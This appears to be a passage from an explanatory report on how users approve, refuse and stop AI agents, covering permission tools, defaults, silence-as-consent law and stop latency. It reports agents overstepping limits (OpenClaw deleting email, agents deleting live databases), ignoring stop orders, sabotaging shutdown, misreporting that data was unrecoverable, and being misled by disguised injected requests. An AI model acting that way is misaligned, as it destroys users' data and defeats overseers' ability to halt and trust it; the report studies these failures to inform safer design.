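Their main criticism is that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant approval prompts and an automated reviewer they can't adjust. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Codex let users switch on an automated reviewer, but only for all tools at once. A household couldn't leave bill payments to the reviewer and still decide on cancellations itself.

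The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but a model sometimes approved actions under it without asking the user. In one test, Claude created an email draft this way, and Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026. A draft is easy to delete, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their request. But users who wanted to make every such decision themselves could only block or disconnect the tool, which meant giving it up.

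ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings. It could open Gmail in that browser without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so. A user who had restricted chat mode's access to their email had therefore not prevented agent mode from opening it.

These products change quickly, and five agents from two companies can't represent the whole market. It's also debatable how much users lose by handing decisions to a reviewer, since Anthropic's reviewer caught dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. But such a reviewer checks for actions that are dangerous in general. Cancelling a subscription is ordinary, so the reviewer is unlikely to block it unless it has information that this household's files have no other copy.

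### Offering narrower permissions

A user who can only allow an action once or always allow the tool may want a choice in between. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a program that offers such choices. It sits between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties:

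- where the data comes from
- where the data goes
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the call does, such as read, write, delete or run a program

The values of each property are ordered and form a mathematical *lattice*. A single file lies within its folder, which lies within the whole computer. Permission to read lies within permission to read and write. A new call falls within an earlier permission only if its value for each of the four properties lies within the value already allowed. Someone who lets the agent read a project folder has therefore allowed it to read any ordinary file there, but not to delete one or to search the rest of the computer.

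For each call, ConLeash applies the most specific rule that covers it. If no rule covers the call, or the most specific rules conflict, it prompts the user. The prompt offers a few permissions, some broader than others, such as this file, this folder or the folder above. The user's answer becomes a rule for later calls.

Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, and these override every permission. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user forbids the agent to send outsiders any files that are not in a project folder. The agent finds a sensitive file elsewhere, disguises the data by compressing it, and tries to email the archive with a tool the user had approved. ConLeash blocks the email because it has carried the file's "sensitive" label over to the archive.

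Li and colleagues tested the system on 984 partly synthetic sequences containing 3,538 tool calls. It made the correct decision on 98.2% of calls. It flagged every call that went beyond an earlier permission, and blocked 341 of the 356 that broke a user's prohibition. Some of the misses involved ideas that its rule language can't express. For instance, it couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it couldn't identify external email addresses.

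Li and colleagues then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which they had identified 291 calls that went beyond earlier permissions. ConLeash detected 278 of these, Claude Code's automated reviewer caught 6, and an "always allow" setting caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the 291 calls were labelled using its own definition of a boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the automated reviewer has a different purpose, which is to judge whether an action is inherently risky. The result shows that ConLeash applies its definition consistently, but not that the developers would have objected to those calls. Flagging 278 calls in 50 sessions would also interrupt the user five or six times per session, sometimes about work they were happy with.

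In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The reported results cover only choices and preferences, so they don't establish that participants stopped more unwanted actions. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, of which ConLeash enforced 45. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", a wording many households would use.

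The method also depends on a language model to describe each call correctly. If the model classifies cancelling the gym and cancelling the cloud storage as the same kind of account change, a broad permission for one could cover the other. If the description shows that ending the storage plan deletes files, ConLeash will prompt the user. The strict logic that follows can't correct a wrong description. Producing the description took 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the logic, although Li and colleagues expect that preparing descriptions in advance would remove most of the delay.

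### A test for a usable refusal

A refusal is usable if the agent continues with the rest of the task, keeps respecting the refusal, and applies it to equivalent actions. A developer can test this by rejecting the cloud-storage cancellation and then reading the log of the agent's tool calls.

After a refusal, the log should show the agent going on to cancel the gym membership and pay the electricity bill. Work may have to stop only if it needs the refused step. If the household asks the agent to move its files to another provider and then refuses to let it read them, the move can't go ahead. The GDPR draws the same distinction between data a service needs and data it can do without.

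The next month's log should also show no new request to cancel the plan, unless something relevant has changed. For example, asking again is helpful if the household has since copied its files elsewhere. The user should be able to withdraw the refusal as easily as they gave it.

To test whether the agent gets around a refusal through equivalent actions, the developer can leave the other routes open and see whether it emails the support desk, removes the payment card or switches to the free plan. A deny button that applies to only one call fails this test, and so does a permanent ban on the "cancel subscription" tool. The refusal has to apply to the result, which here is losing the files, but it shouldn't rule out a cheaper plan with enough space for them. If the agent can't tell whether the user's objection extends to another action, it should ask before taking it.

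## What happens when the user does not answer

Even a user who is free to refuse has to reply to do so, and many of an agent's messages get no reply because the user is asleep, at work or tired of reading them. What the agent does then depends on its rule for handling silence.

Suppose an agent announces 1,000 actions in a year and 50 of them are unwanted. The user answers one message in ten, always correctly, but is no more likely to answer when the action is unwanted. That leaves 900 actions unanswered, 45 of them unwanted. If silence means "proceed", the agent takes all 45, and the user has stopped only five. If silence means "wait", the agent takes none of the 45, but it also holds back 855 actions that the user wanted. Persuading the user to answer twice as many messages would stop five more unwanted actions, whereas changing the rule from "proceed" to "wait" would stop 45 more.

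### How strongly defaults hold

A *default* is the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another, so a silence rule is a default for a single action. Some of the best-known evidence on defaults comes from the 401(k), a retirement savings plan that American employers offer. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a company that began to enrol new employees automatically unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among employees hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired the year before. Many of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. They may have stayed in the plan because they thought saving was wise, but it is less likely that so many of them independently preferred the same rate and fund.

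Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that each compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. But the effect varied widely. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a clear increase, ten no clear effect and two a decrease.

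Researchers suggest that people may keep a default because they put off deciding, avoid the effort of changing it, take it as advice, or see it as something they already have and don't want to lose. Madrian and Shea thought that both inertia and implied advice played a part. Users who stay silent because they trust an agent's recommendation are expressing some agreement, though the agent may not have meant to recommend anything, but we can't infer what users want if they stay silent because answering is a nuisance.

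Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when they seemed to convey a recommendation or the status quo, but found no link between those effects and the effort of opting out. This missing link is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because two coders judged from the study designs how well each explanation applied, and few of the studies varied effort by much. Governments and companies vary it far more. Chile, for example, let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

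Researchers also dispute the size of default effects. An earlier analysis of many kinds of *nudge*, meaning a change to how a choice is set up that leaves every option open, put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43, which left the question undecided. The research-methods blog Data Colada objects that an average over such different interventions means little, with or without the correction.

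That objection is persuasive, since automatic pension enrolment and smaller dinner plates are very different interventions. Studies of defaults alone give larger figures. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* put the effect at 0.58 standard deviations, though with only 14 observations and a range of 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults often have a large effect, but nobody can predict the effect of a new one from the average.

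Time pressure accounts for some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Telling people about a default may not weaken it, because the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) found that disclosing a nudge does not change how susceptible people are to it, although it matters whether they already wanted the option. An agent that adds "I will take silence as a yes" to its messages is being honest, but it may therefore not get many more answers.

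Defaults also weaken over the years. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed 118,367 employees at nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic contribution increases, or both. It estimated that these policies raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, compared with 2.6% using the assumptions of early studies. Employees who were not subject to automatic enrolment caught up by raising their own contributions, and many people withdrew their savings when they changed jobs. In a larger group of 21 plans with automatic increases, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third.

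These employees had plenty of time to object, and more than half of them did, so early silence is not reliable evidence of agreement. A poor pension default does limited harm because people can change their contributions later, but a household that discovers its missing files a year later can't undo the loss.

### Cookie banners

Cookie banners resemble an agent's messages more closely than pensions do, because website visitors respond to them in seconds and usually want to get on with something else. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over four months. When the banner left every optional purpose switched off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all purposes.

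*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports from the same research that acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected. The two low figures differ, possibly because they cover different groups of visitors, but the difference is tiny compared with the effect of preselection. Visitors' opinions about tracking are very unlikely to have varied that much between banners.

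Neither version measures how many people would accept tracking after thinking about it. Someone who leaves every box empty may object to tracking or may just want the banner to disappear. In a follow-up survey of more than 100 visitors, people commonly said they consented because they believed the website would not work otherwise.

Nouwens and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using a browser extension to show 40 participants eight banner designs. Moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but this is more direct evidence that effort matters than the coders' ratings of earlier studies, because moving the button made refusing harder but still possible.

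Some websites treat visitors who never answer a consent banner as having agreed. Utz and colleagues found that 27.8% of 1,000 banners sampled from popular European sites offered no choice and treated continued use of the site as agreement. Nouwens and colleagues scanned 680 British sites for forms of implied consent, including scrolling, reloading the page and closing the banner. They judged that only 11.8% met minimum requirements based on European law.

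### The Windows 10 upgrade

In 2016, Microsoft was offering users of Windows 7 and 8.1 a free upgrade to Windows 10. An on-screen notice gave the date of a scheduled upgrade. Many people clicked the red cross in the corner, as they would to dismiss any other window, but the upgrade stayed scheduled. To prevent it, they had to find a link in the notice that let them change the date or cancel. Some returned to their computers to find a new operating system. After complaints, Microsoft announced in late June that it would add a clear option to decline, and that clicking the cross would dismiss the notice without starting the upgrade.

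Most people who clicked the cross on the notice would have meant "no" or "not now", but Microsoft's software treated the click as a failure to answer, and therefore as permission to upgrade. The notice did meet the formal requirements of a veto window, because it gave a date and a way to cancel. Microsoft also had a case for the upgrade itself, which was free, brought newer security features and could be reversed for about a month.

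An agent's developer also has to decide what the agent should do when a user closes a permission prompt, leaves the page or replies about something else. The user hasn't approved the action in any of these cases. Closing the prompt is better treated as a refusal of that request, since someone who wanted the action could have pressed "allow".

### How the law treats silence

In its Planet49 judgment of October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a preticked box ticked was not valid consent. Planet49 had run an online lottery with a ticked box on the entry form that allowed it to track entrants' browsing. Entrants could untick the box and still take part. The Court reasoned that it would be practically impossible to establish whether someone who had done nothing had agreed, or had even known what they were agreeing to. The GDPR states explicitly that silence, preticked boxes and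 inactivity are not consent. The judgment did not settle whether consent is freely given when a service depends on it.

The Court's reasoning is about evidence, so it applies well beyond cookies. An agent's log may show a message sent at 16:00 and no reply by 18:00. The log looks the same whether the user read the message and was content, misread it or never saw it.

US law is more tolerant. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a *negative option* as any sales term under which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance and permission to charge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has regulated such offers since 1973 and considers them lawful and often useful. Its original rule covers *prenotification plans*, such as a book club that announces its next title and ships it unless the member declines by a deadline. The rule doesn't cover other negative options,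 such as subscriptions that renew automatically and free trials that turn into paid ones.

Congress filled part of this gap in 2010 with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. An online seller using a negative option must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop further charges. In 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis, but the court did not reject the idea behind the rule.

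That decision restored the 1973 rule, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. The FTC has continued to act against companies under the 2010 law and its general powers, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). It began work on a possible replacement in March 2026, but Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the agency included no draft text in its opening document and asked whether a new rule was necessary. Some local governments have moved faster, including New York City, which now requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*.

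These laws were written for companies that charge customers or handle their data, not for agents that act on a user's behalf. But the book club is a close match for an agent that announces an action and proceeds unless the user objects. The member knowingly accepted the silence rule on joining. A household could likewise agree in advance that its agent may cancel any subscription costing less than $10 a month, after a day's notice. When the household then says nothing, the agent is carrying out that earlier decision. If the agent first mentions the rule in the message about the cloud-storage plan, the household has made no earlier decision for the agent to rely on.

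### Timeouts and overnight work

Software often limits how long it will wait for an answer. When this *timeout* expires, the program has to return a result to the agent. If it returns "approved", the permission prompt was really an announcement with a veto window rather than an approval gate, even though it had buttons marked "allow" and "deny". If the prompt appears at 02:00 with a ten-minute timeout, a user who sleeps through it has no more control than if the agent had acted silently.

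Returning "denied" is safer than returning "approved", but it can mislead the agent. The agent may conclude that the user objects to the cancellation and look for another way to complete the task, or it may record a lasting preference that the user never expressed. Returning "no answer" is accurate, and it lets the agent leave the request open, carry on with the rest of its work and ask again at a reasonable hour.

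An agent can create a similar arrangement in ordinary chat by writing "I will proceed unless you object". This works only if the surrounding software enforces a delay, because otherwise the agent can go ahead immediately.

The rule for handling silence matters more in overnight runs because the agent may reach dozens of decisions before anyone can answer. It should usually keep doing work that is easy to discard, and wait for an answer before any step that gives the work wider effect. If it waited at every uncertain step, it might stop minutes after the user went to bed, and if it never waited, it might spend the night building on its own mistakes.

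Some companies already organise coding this way. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has them return *pull requests* by morning. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other developers can inspect before merging it. The agent can work for hours without answers, but its proposal waits for review. The household's agent could compare storage plans overnight, list the files each would affect and fill in the cancellation form, but not submit it until someone has agreed. This protects the user only if the preparation is harmless. A coding agent with access to a live database can delete records before anyone sees its pull request.

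### Claude Code's new default

Until 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans asked for approval by default. From that date they began in "auto mode", in which the automated reviewer allows or blocks actions. Anthropic moved users who had never set a default to the new mode automatically and notified them in the product. Users who had set a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and any default that they or their administrator had pinned stayed in place. Anyone could change back with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, unless an administrator had fixed the setting.

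The change therefore combined notice with a new default that users could reverse. A user who ignored the notice was switched to the automated reviewer, and actions it allowed then ran without waiting for the user to answer. If the reviewer blocked an action, Claude usually looked for a safer method or asked the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returned to manual approval.

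Anthropic mainly argued that people approve prompts by reflex, and that the reviewer had caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers in its experiment. It also wanted Claude to work longer without interruption, and reported that at companies that had adopted auto mode, the people using it produced about 25% more pull requests. The company stopped charging individual and team users for the reviewer's extra computation.

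Many users also gained protection they hadn't had before, because auto mode suspends the very broad permission rules they had written to avoid prompts.

The evidence for some of these benefits is weaker. People who chose auto mode may already have been more productive, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean better software. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

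A fair objection is that Anthropic could have asked everyone to choose, using the one-time question it was prepared to show users who had set a different default. The research on defaults suggests that many people will stay in auto mode even if they would have chosen another mode, so its later popularity will be poor evidence that they prefer it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers running its agents for longer.

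Anthropic could reply that manual approval was also a default, that few users had deliberately chosen it, and that many would have clicked through a one-time question without thinking, as they do with permission prompts. This reasonably defends having a default and making it the safer option for a typical user. It doesn't explain why Anthropic shouldn't also have asked users without a setting, since one question per account would hardly cause fatigue.

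Under the new default, someone who reads every command carefully loses a working veto unless they notice the change and reverse it. Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that the reviewer doesn't eliminate risk. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published data cover only Claude Code, so they are little guide to how well auto mode would work for an agent that handles subscriptions or email.

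### When silence justifies going ahead

No single silence rule suits every action, but a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the chance that an action is unwanted given that the user has said nothing, *H* the harm if it is unwanted, and *B* the benefit lost by waiting if it is wanted. Compared with waiting, going ahead gains *B* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *H* with probability *q*. The agent should therefore proceed only if

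*qH* < (1 − *q*)*B*.

Suppose the cloud-storage plan renews for $20 at 18:00, so waiting any longer loses the whole saving. A user who knew all the facts would refuse only if the files had no other copy, so *q* is 5%. The expected harm is 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, and the expected benefit is 0.95 × $20 = $19. Since $50 exceeds $19, the agent should wait. (The benefit is not the full $20 because the calculation gives no credit for saving the fee on a plan that the household needed.)

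If the provider keeps deleted files for a grace period, the household might be able to recover them with $10 worth of effort. A mistake is just as likely as before but would do less harm, so the expected harm falls to $0.50. That is well below $19, so the agent should proceed.

The same rule can be written as *q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*), which gives the highest tolerable chance that the action is unwanted. This limit is about 2% when the files would be lost for good and 67% when the household can recover them for $10.

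*B* is often smaller than it looks, because it is only the benefit lost by waiting, not the whole benefit of the action. If the plan renews in three weeks, the household loses nothing when the agent waits until morning, so any chance of harm is a reason to wait. Likewise, an agent whose question goes unanswered during an overnight run need not lose the whole night's work if it can do something else in the meantime.

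The value of *q* depends on what the user's silence reveals. Suppose the chance that the cancellation is unwanted is 5% before the agent announces it, and let *c* be the share of unwanted actions that the user would notice and refuse in time. If the user never objects to a wanted action, Bayes' rule gives

*q* = 0.05(1 − *c*) / (1 − 0.05*c*).

When the user is asleep, *c* is zero and *q* stays at 5%. An attentive user's silence lowers *q*, but *c* has to exceed 62% before *q* falls below the 2% threshold. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, a rate that would lower *q* only to about 4.3%. Even the participants in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of overreach. Both groups had to answer each prompt, so people who can ignore a message would probably catch less.

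The calculation considers only the outcome, and better estimates would not change that. With the $10 recovery cost, it would allow a cancellation that had a 60% chance of being unwanted, and a household might reasonably resent an agent that kept doing things the household would probably have refused. The rule is therefore best used only to decide whether to wait for an answer before acting within the authority the user has already granted, because a favorable result does not extend that authority.

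It also relies on someone estimating the harm correctly, and the agent may be badly placed to do so. If the agent thought the files were worth $100 instead of $1,000, it would weigh an expected harm of $5 against a benefit of $19 and cancel the plan.

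## Whether an objection arrives in time and stops the action

A user's clear "no" stops the action only if it reaches the right software in time. Six things have to happen between the announcement and the halt, and the household could lose its files if any of them fails.

| What has to happen | How it could fail for the cloud-storage plan |
|---|---|
| The notice reaches the user | The phone is switched off. |
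| The user decides | Checking whether the files have another copy takes ten minutes, and the user has five. |
| The user sends the order | The stop button exists only in the desktop app, and the user is on a train. |
| The agent's software receives the order | The order waits in a queue until the agent finishes its current work. |
| The running action halts | The storage provider has already accepted the cancellation. |
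| Queued and delegated actions halt | A second agent, which the first one asked to close the account, carries on. |

The last three rows make up the *stop latency*, the time from a user's order to stop until the agent stops acting. This delay uses up part of the veto window. Suppose the agent announces at 17:55 that it will cancel the plan at 18:00. The message takes 5 seconds to arrive. The user notices it three minutes later, spends a minute working out what the cancellation would mean for the files, and types an objection in 10 seconds. That leaves 45 seconds. The objection saves the files if the software acts on it within a second, but it comes too late if the agent reads new messages only after finishing a piece of work 90 seconds later.

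The user behaved the same way in both cases. If stopping the action takes 90 seconds, a five-minute window gives the household only three and a half minutes to object in time, and the household can't tell this until it objects.

### Reported cases of late and failed stops

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, three of which concern a user's power to stop the agent. An incident could count under several kinds. The paper also groups the incidents by how much the agent did on its own. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

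| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could see the failure, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The user had no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |

These are counts of reported cases, so they don't measure how often such failures occur. Journalists write about deleted databases but rarely about stop buttons that worked. The count is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the databases hold about 200 more.

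Late interventions are concentrated at high autonomy, which is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of such differences. Their incidents span a decade, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems. Still, the pattern is consistent with how agents act. In one of the 54 cases, an attacker disguised a request as routine administration, and a financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

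Failed stops are spread more evenly across chatbots and agents, because a chatbot can also ignore an objection. Users of the companion app Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. With an agent, the same failure has effects outside the conversation. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians on unnecessary visits while staff tried to stop it, and halting the software did not recall the technicians already on the road.

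When people regained control, they generally did so from outside the system they had been using to give instructions. One man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was away, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it.

### OpenClaw, PocketOS and Replit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so, but it started deleting email.

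Yue could watch this happen because the chat showed the agent's commands. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes the screenshots. In a comment in one command, the agent announced that it would "trash EVERYTHING" older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 18:00 she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 18:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 18:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03, but the agent carried on. She finally stopped it by running to the Mac mini that hosted it and killing its processes.

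She received and understood the announcements and objected within about a minute, but the agent failed to stop when ordered. It was still working when she sent her third order, so the stop latency was at least a minute, and it might have been far longer if she had been away from home. Wang and colleagues report that she permanently lost more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete her email.

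Yue traced the original mistake to *compaction*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". But she had explicitly asked for an approval gate, and for weeks the agent had behaved as if she had one.

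In the PocketOS case, nobody had time to object. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Wang and colleagues add that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token that PocketOS had obtained for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. The reports mention no announcement beforehand. The agent later conceded that it had violated every principle it had been given.

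A stop button would have been useless, because the agent deleted the data with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. Railway later recovered the database. In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds. This agent, like others, used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour veto window to deletions made that way.

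Replit's coding agent acted against an objection its user had made in advance. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted his live database during this freeze and told him only afterwards, in a message that acknowledged both the freeze and the lack of permission.

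The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. SaaStr later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which gives the second explanation some support. A more trusting user might have given up on data that still existed.

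Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both measures use software to enforce the kind of restriction Lemkin had tried to impose through typed instructions.

### Typed orders and enforced stops

A typed order to stop reaches the model as text, like any other chat message. For it to work, the software must deliver it between steps of the agent's work, and the model must prioritize it over the unfinished task and issue no more tool calls. An enforced stop bypasses the model by halting the program that runs the tool calls.

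Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded as a command. None of her messages consisted of that word alone. A version released just after the incident added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *FAQ* now also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders would work today.

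The list of stop phrases is a real improvement, but a message must match one of them exactly. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, so by default OpenClaw treats it as guidance for the model to consider at its next step. A panicking user is unlikely to remember which wordings are commands and which are suggestions, since both look the same in the chat. A visible stop button would avoid the problem.

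*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) tested how models respond to orders they are free to ignore. Agents ran a harmless check of a server's disk space, memory and workload, and received an order to halt after the first or second command. The order appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of the 40 runs. They never mentioned the order to stop when it was in the command output. When it was a message, they acknowledged it all 20 times but still ran about two and a half more commands on average. They tended to finish the job and then report that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order was in the command output.

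Munirathinam also tested a notice that asked agents to stay out of the server altogether, which they saw on connecting.

| Model | Withdrew when asked not to start | Stopped when asked during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A model that respects a "keep out" notice therefore may not respect an order to stop. GPT-4o mini always obeyed the notice but never obeyed the order. One plausible reason is that an agent that has begun a task tries to finish it. Gemini doesn't fit that explanation because it complied more often during the task, although with only 20 runs in each test, the difference could be chance.

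In the enforced version, Munirathinam's program scanned every tool result for the halt order and shut down the agent's loop if it found one. This stopped all 120 runs across six models. When the same models could decide for themselves whether to stop on the same task, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. Cutting off the loop is bound to stop the agent, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program worked, including with models that issue several tool calls at once.

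The samples are small, and most of the models are well behind those in use in late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The task was also read-only. An agent that ignores an order to stop measuring disk space does no damage, and it might respond differently to an order to stop deleting files. But the case for enforcement would hold even if a newer model obeyed 19 times out of 20, because the user would still have a one-in-twenty chance of being ignored, probably without knowing why.

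The agent must also be unable to tamper with an enforced stop. Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and others (2025) in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. One did so in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

Typed instructions can be more precise than a stop button. "Keep sorting, but don't delete anything" preserves useful work that a stop button would end. A sudden stop can also leave a job half done, for example with files removed from one folder and not yet saved in another. It is sensible for the software to halt the agent first and for the user to explain afterwards what it may continue. If the explanation is then lost or misread, the agent is at least not acting on the mistake in the meantime.

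### How long people need before they can intervene

Fast stopping helps only if the user already knows something is wrong. Some of the best measurements of how long people take to realize this come from automated driving, where a car may prompt a person who has been doing something else to take over.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive an automated car in a simulator and asked them to resume control at random, non-urgent moments. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they were slower and more variable when they had been busy with another task. The range is more useful here than an average because a response window that suits the typical driver is too short for many others.

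A driver can also take the wheel before understanding the surrounding traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and then asked them to reconstruct what they had seen. People placed the surrounding cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

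These figures are probably a lower limit for agents, because a driver is already facing the road and knows what a dangerous situation looks like. The household's user may be cooking when the message arrives and may not remember what is in the cloud storage. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people checking an agent's answers needed nearly four minutes to identify a wrong one, even with a record of the agent's steps.

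Warnings don't necessarily restore attention either. Wang and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who died in 2016 after using Autopilot for 37 minutes of his final trip. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months. Users who have long experience with an agent that works well could similarly be slow to react when it fails.

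Some agents can do damage before any human could respond. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady pace, that is nearly 480 files a second. A user who reacted as quickly as the fastest driver in the simulator would have lost about 900 files, and one as slow as the slowest driver about 12,000. Both figures assume that the agent stopped the instant the user objected.

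For such actions, the software has to wait until the veto window closes before starting the action. The window has to be longer than the time slower users need to notice the message, understand it and respond, plus the time the software takes to stop. Suppose half of users respond to a message within two minutes and 95% within half an hour. A two-minute window would then be too short for half of them even if the software stopped instantly, while a window of a little over half an hour would give 95% of them time to object.

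### Queued and delegated actions

Stopping the agent's current action may leave other work running, such as queued steps, background programs or tasks passed to other agents. In the code behind OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the stop command ends the current run, clears queued follow-up messages and stops the helper agents that the run started. It does not stop background programs. OpenClaw's *FAQ* advises the user to ask the agent to kill those, which makes the user dependent on the model again.

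Stopping an action is harder when the other agents involved belong to someone else. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed such problems. It warns that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, the withdrawal may not reach every agent, and some may continue as though they still had permission. Companies further along the chain may already have stored the user's data. In one example, an agent gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

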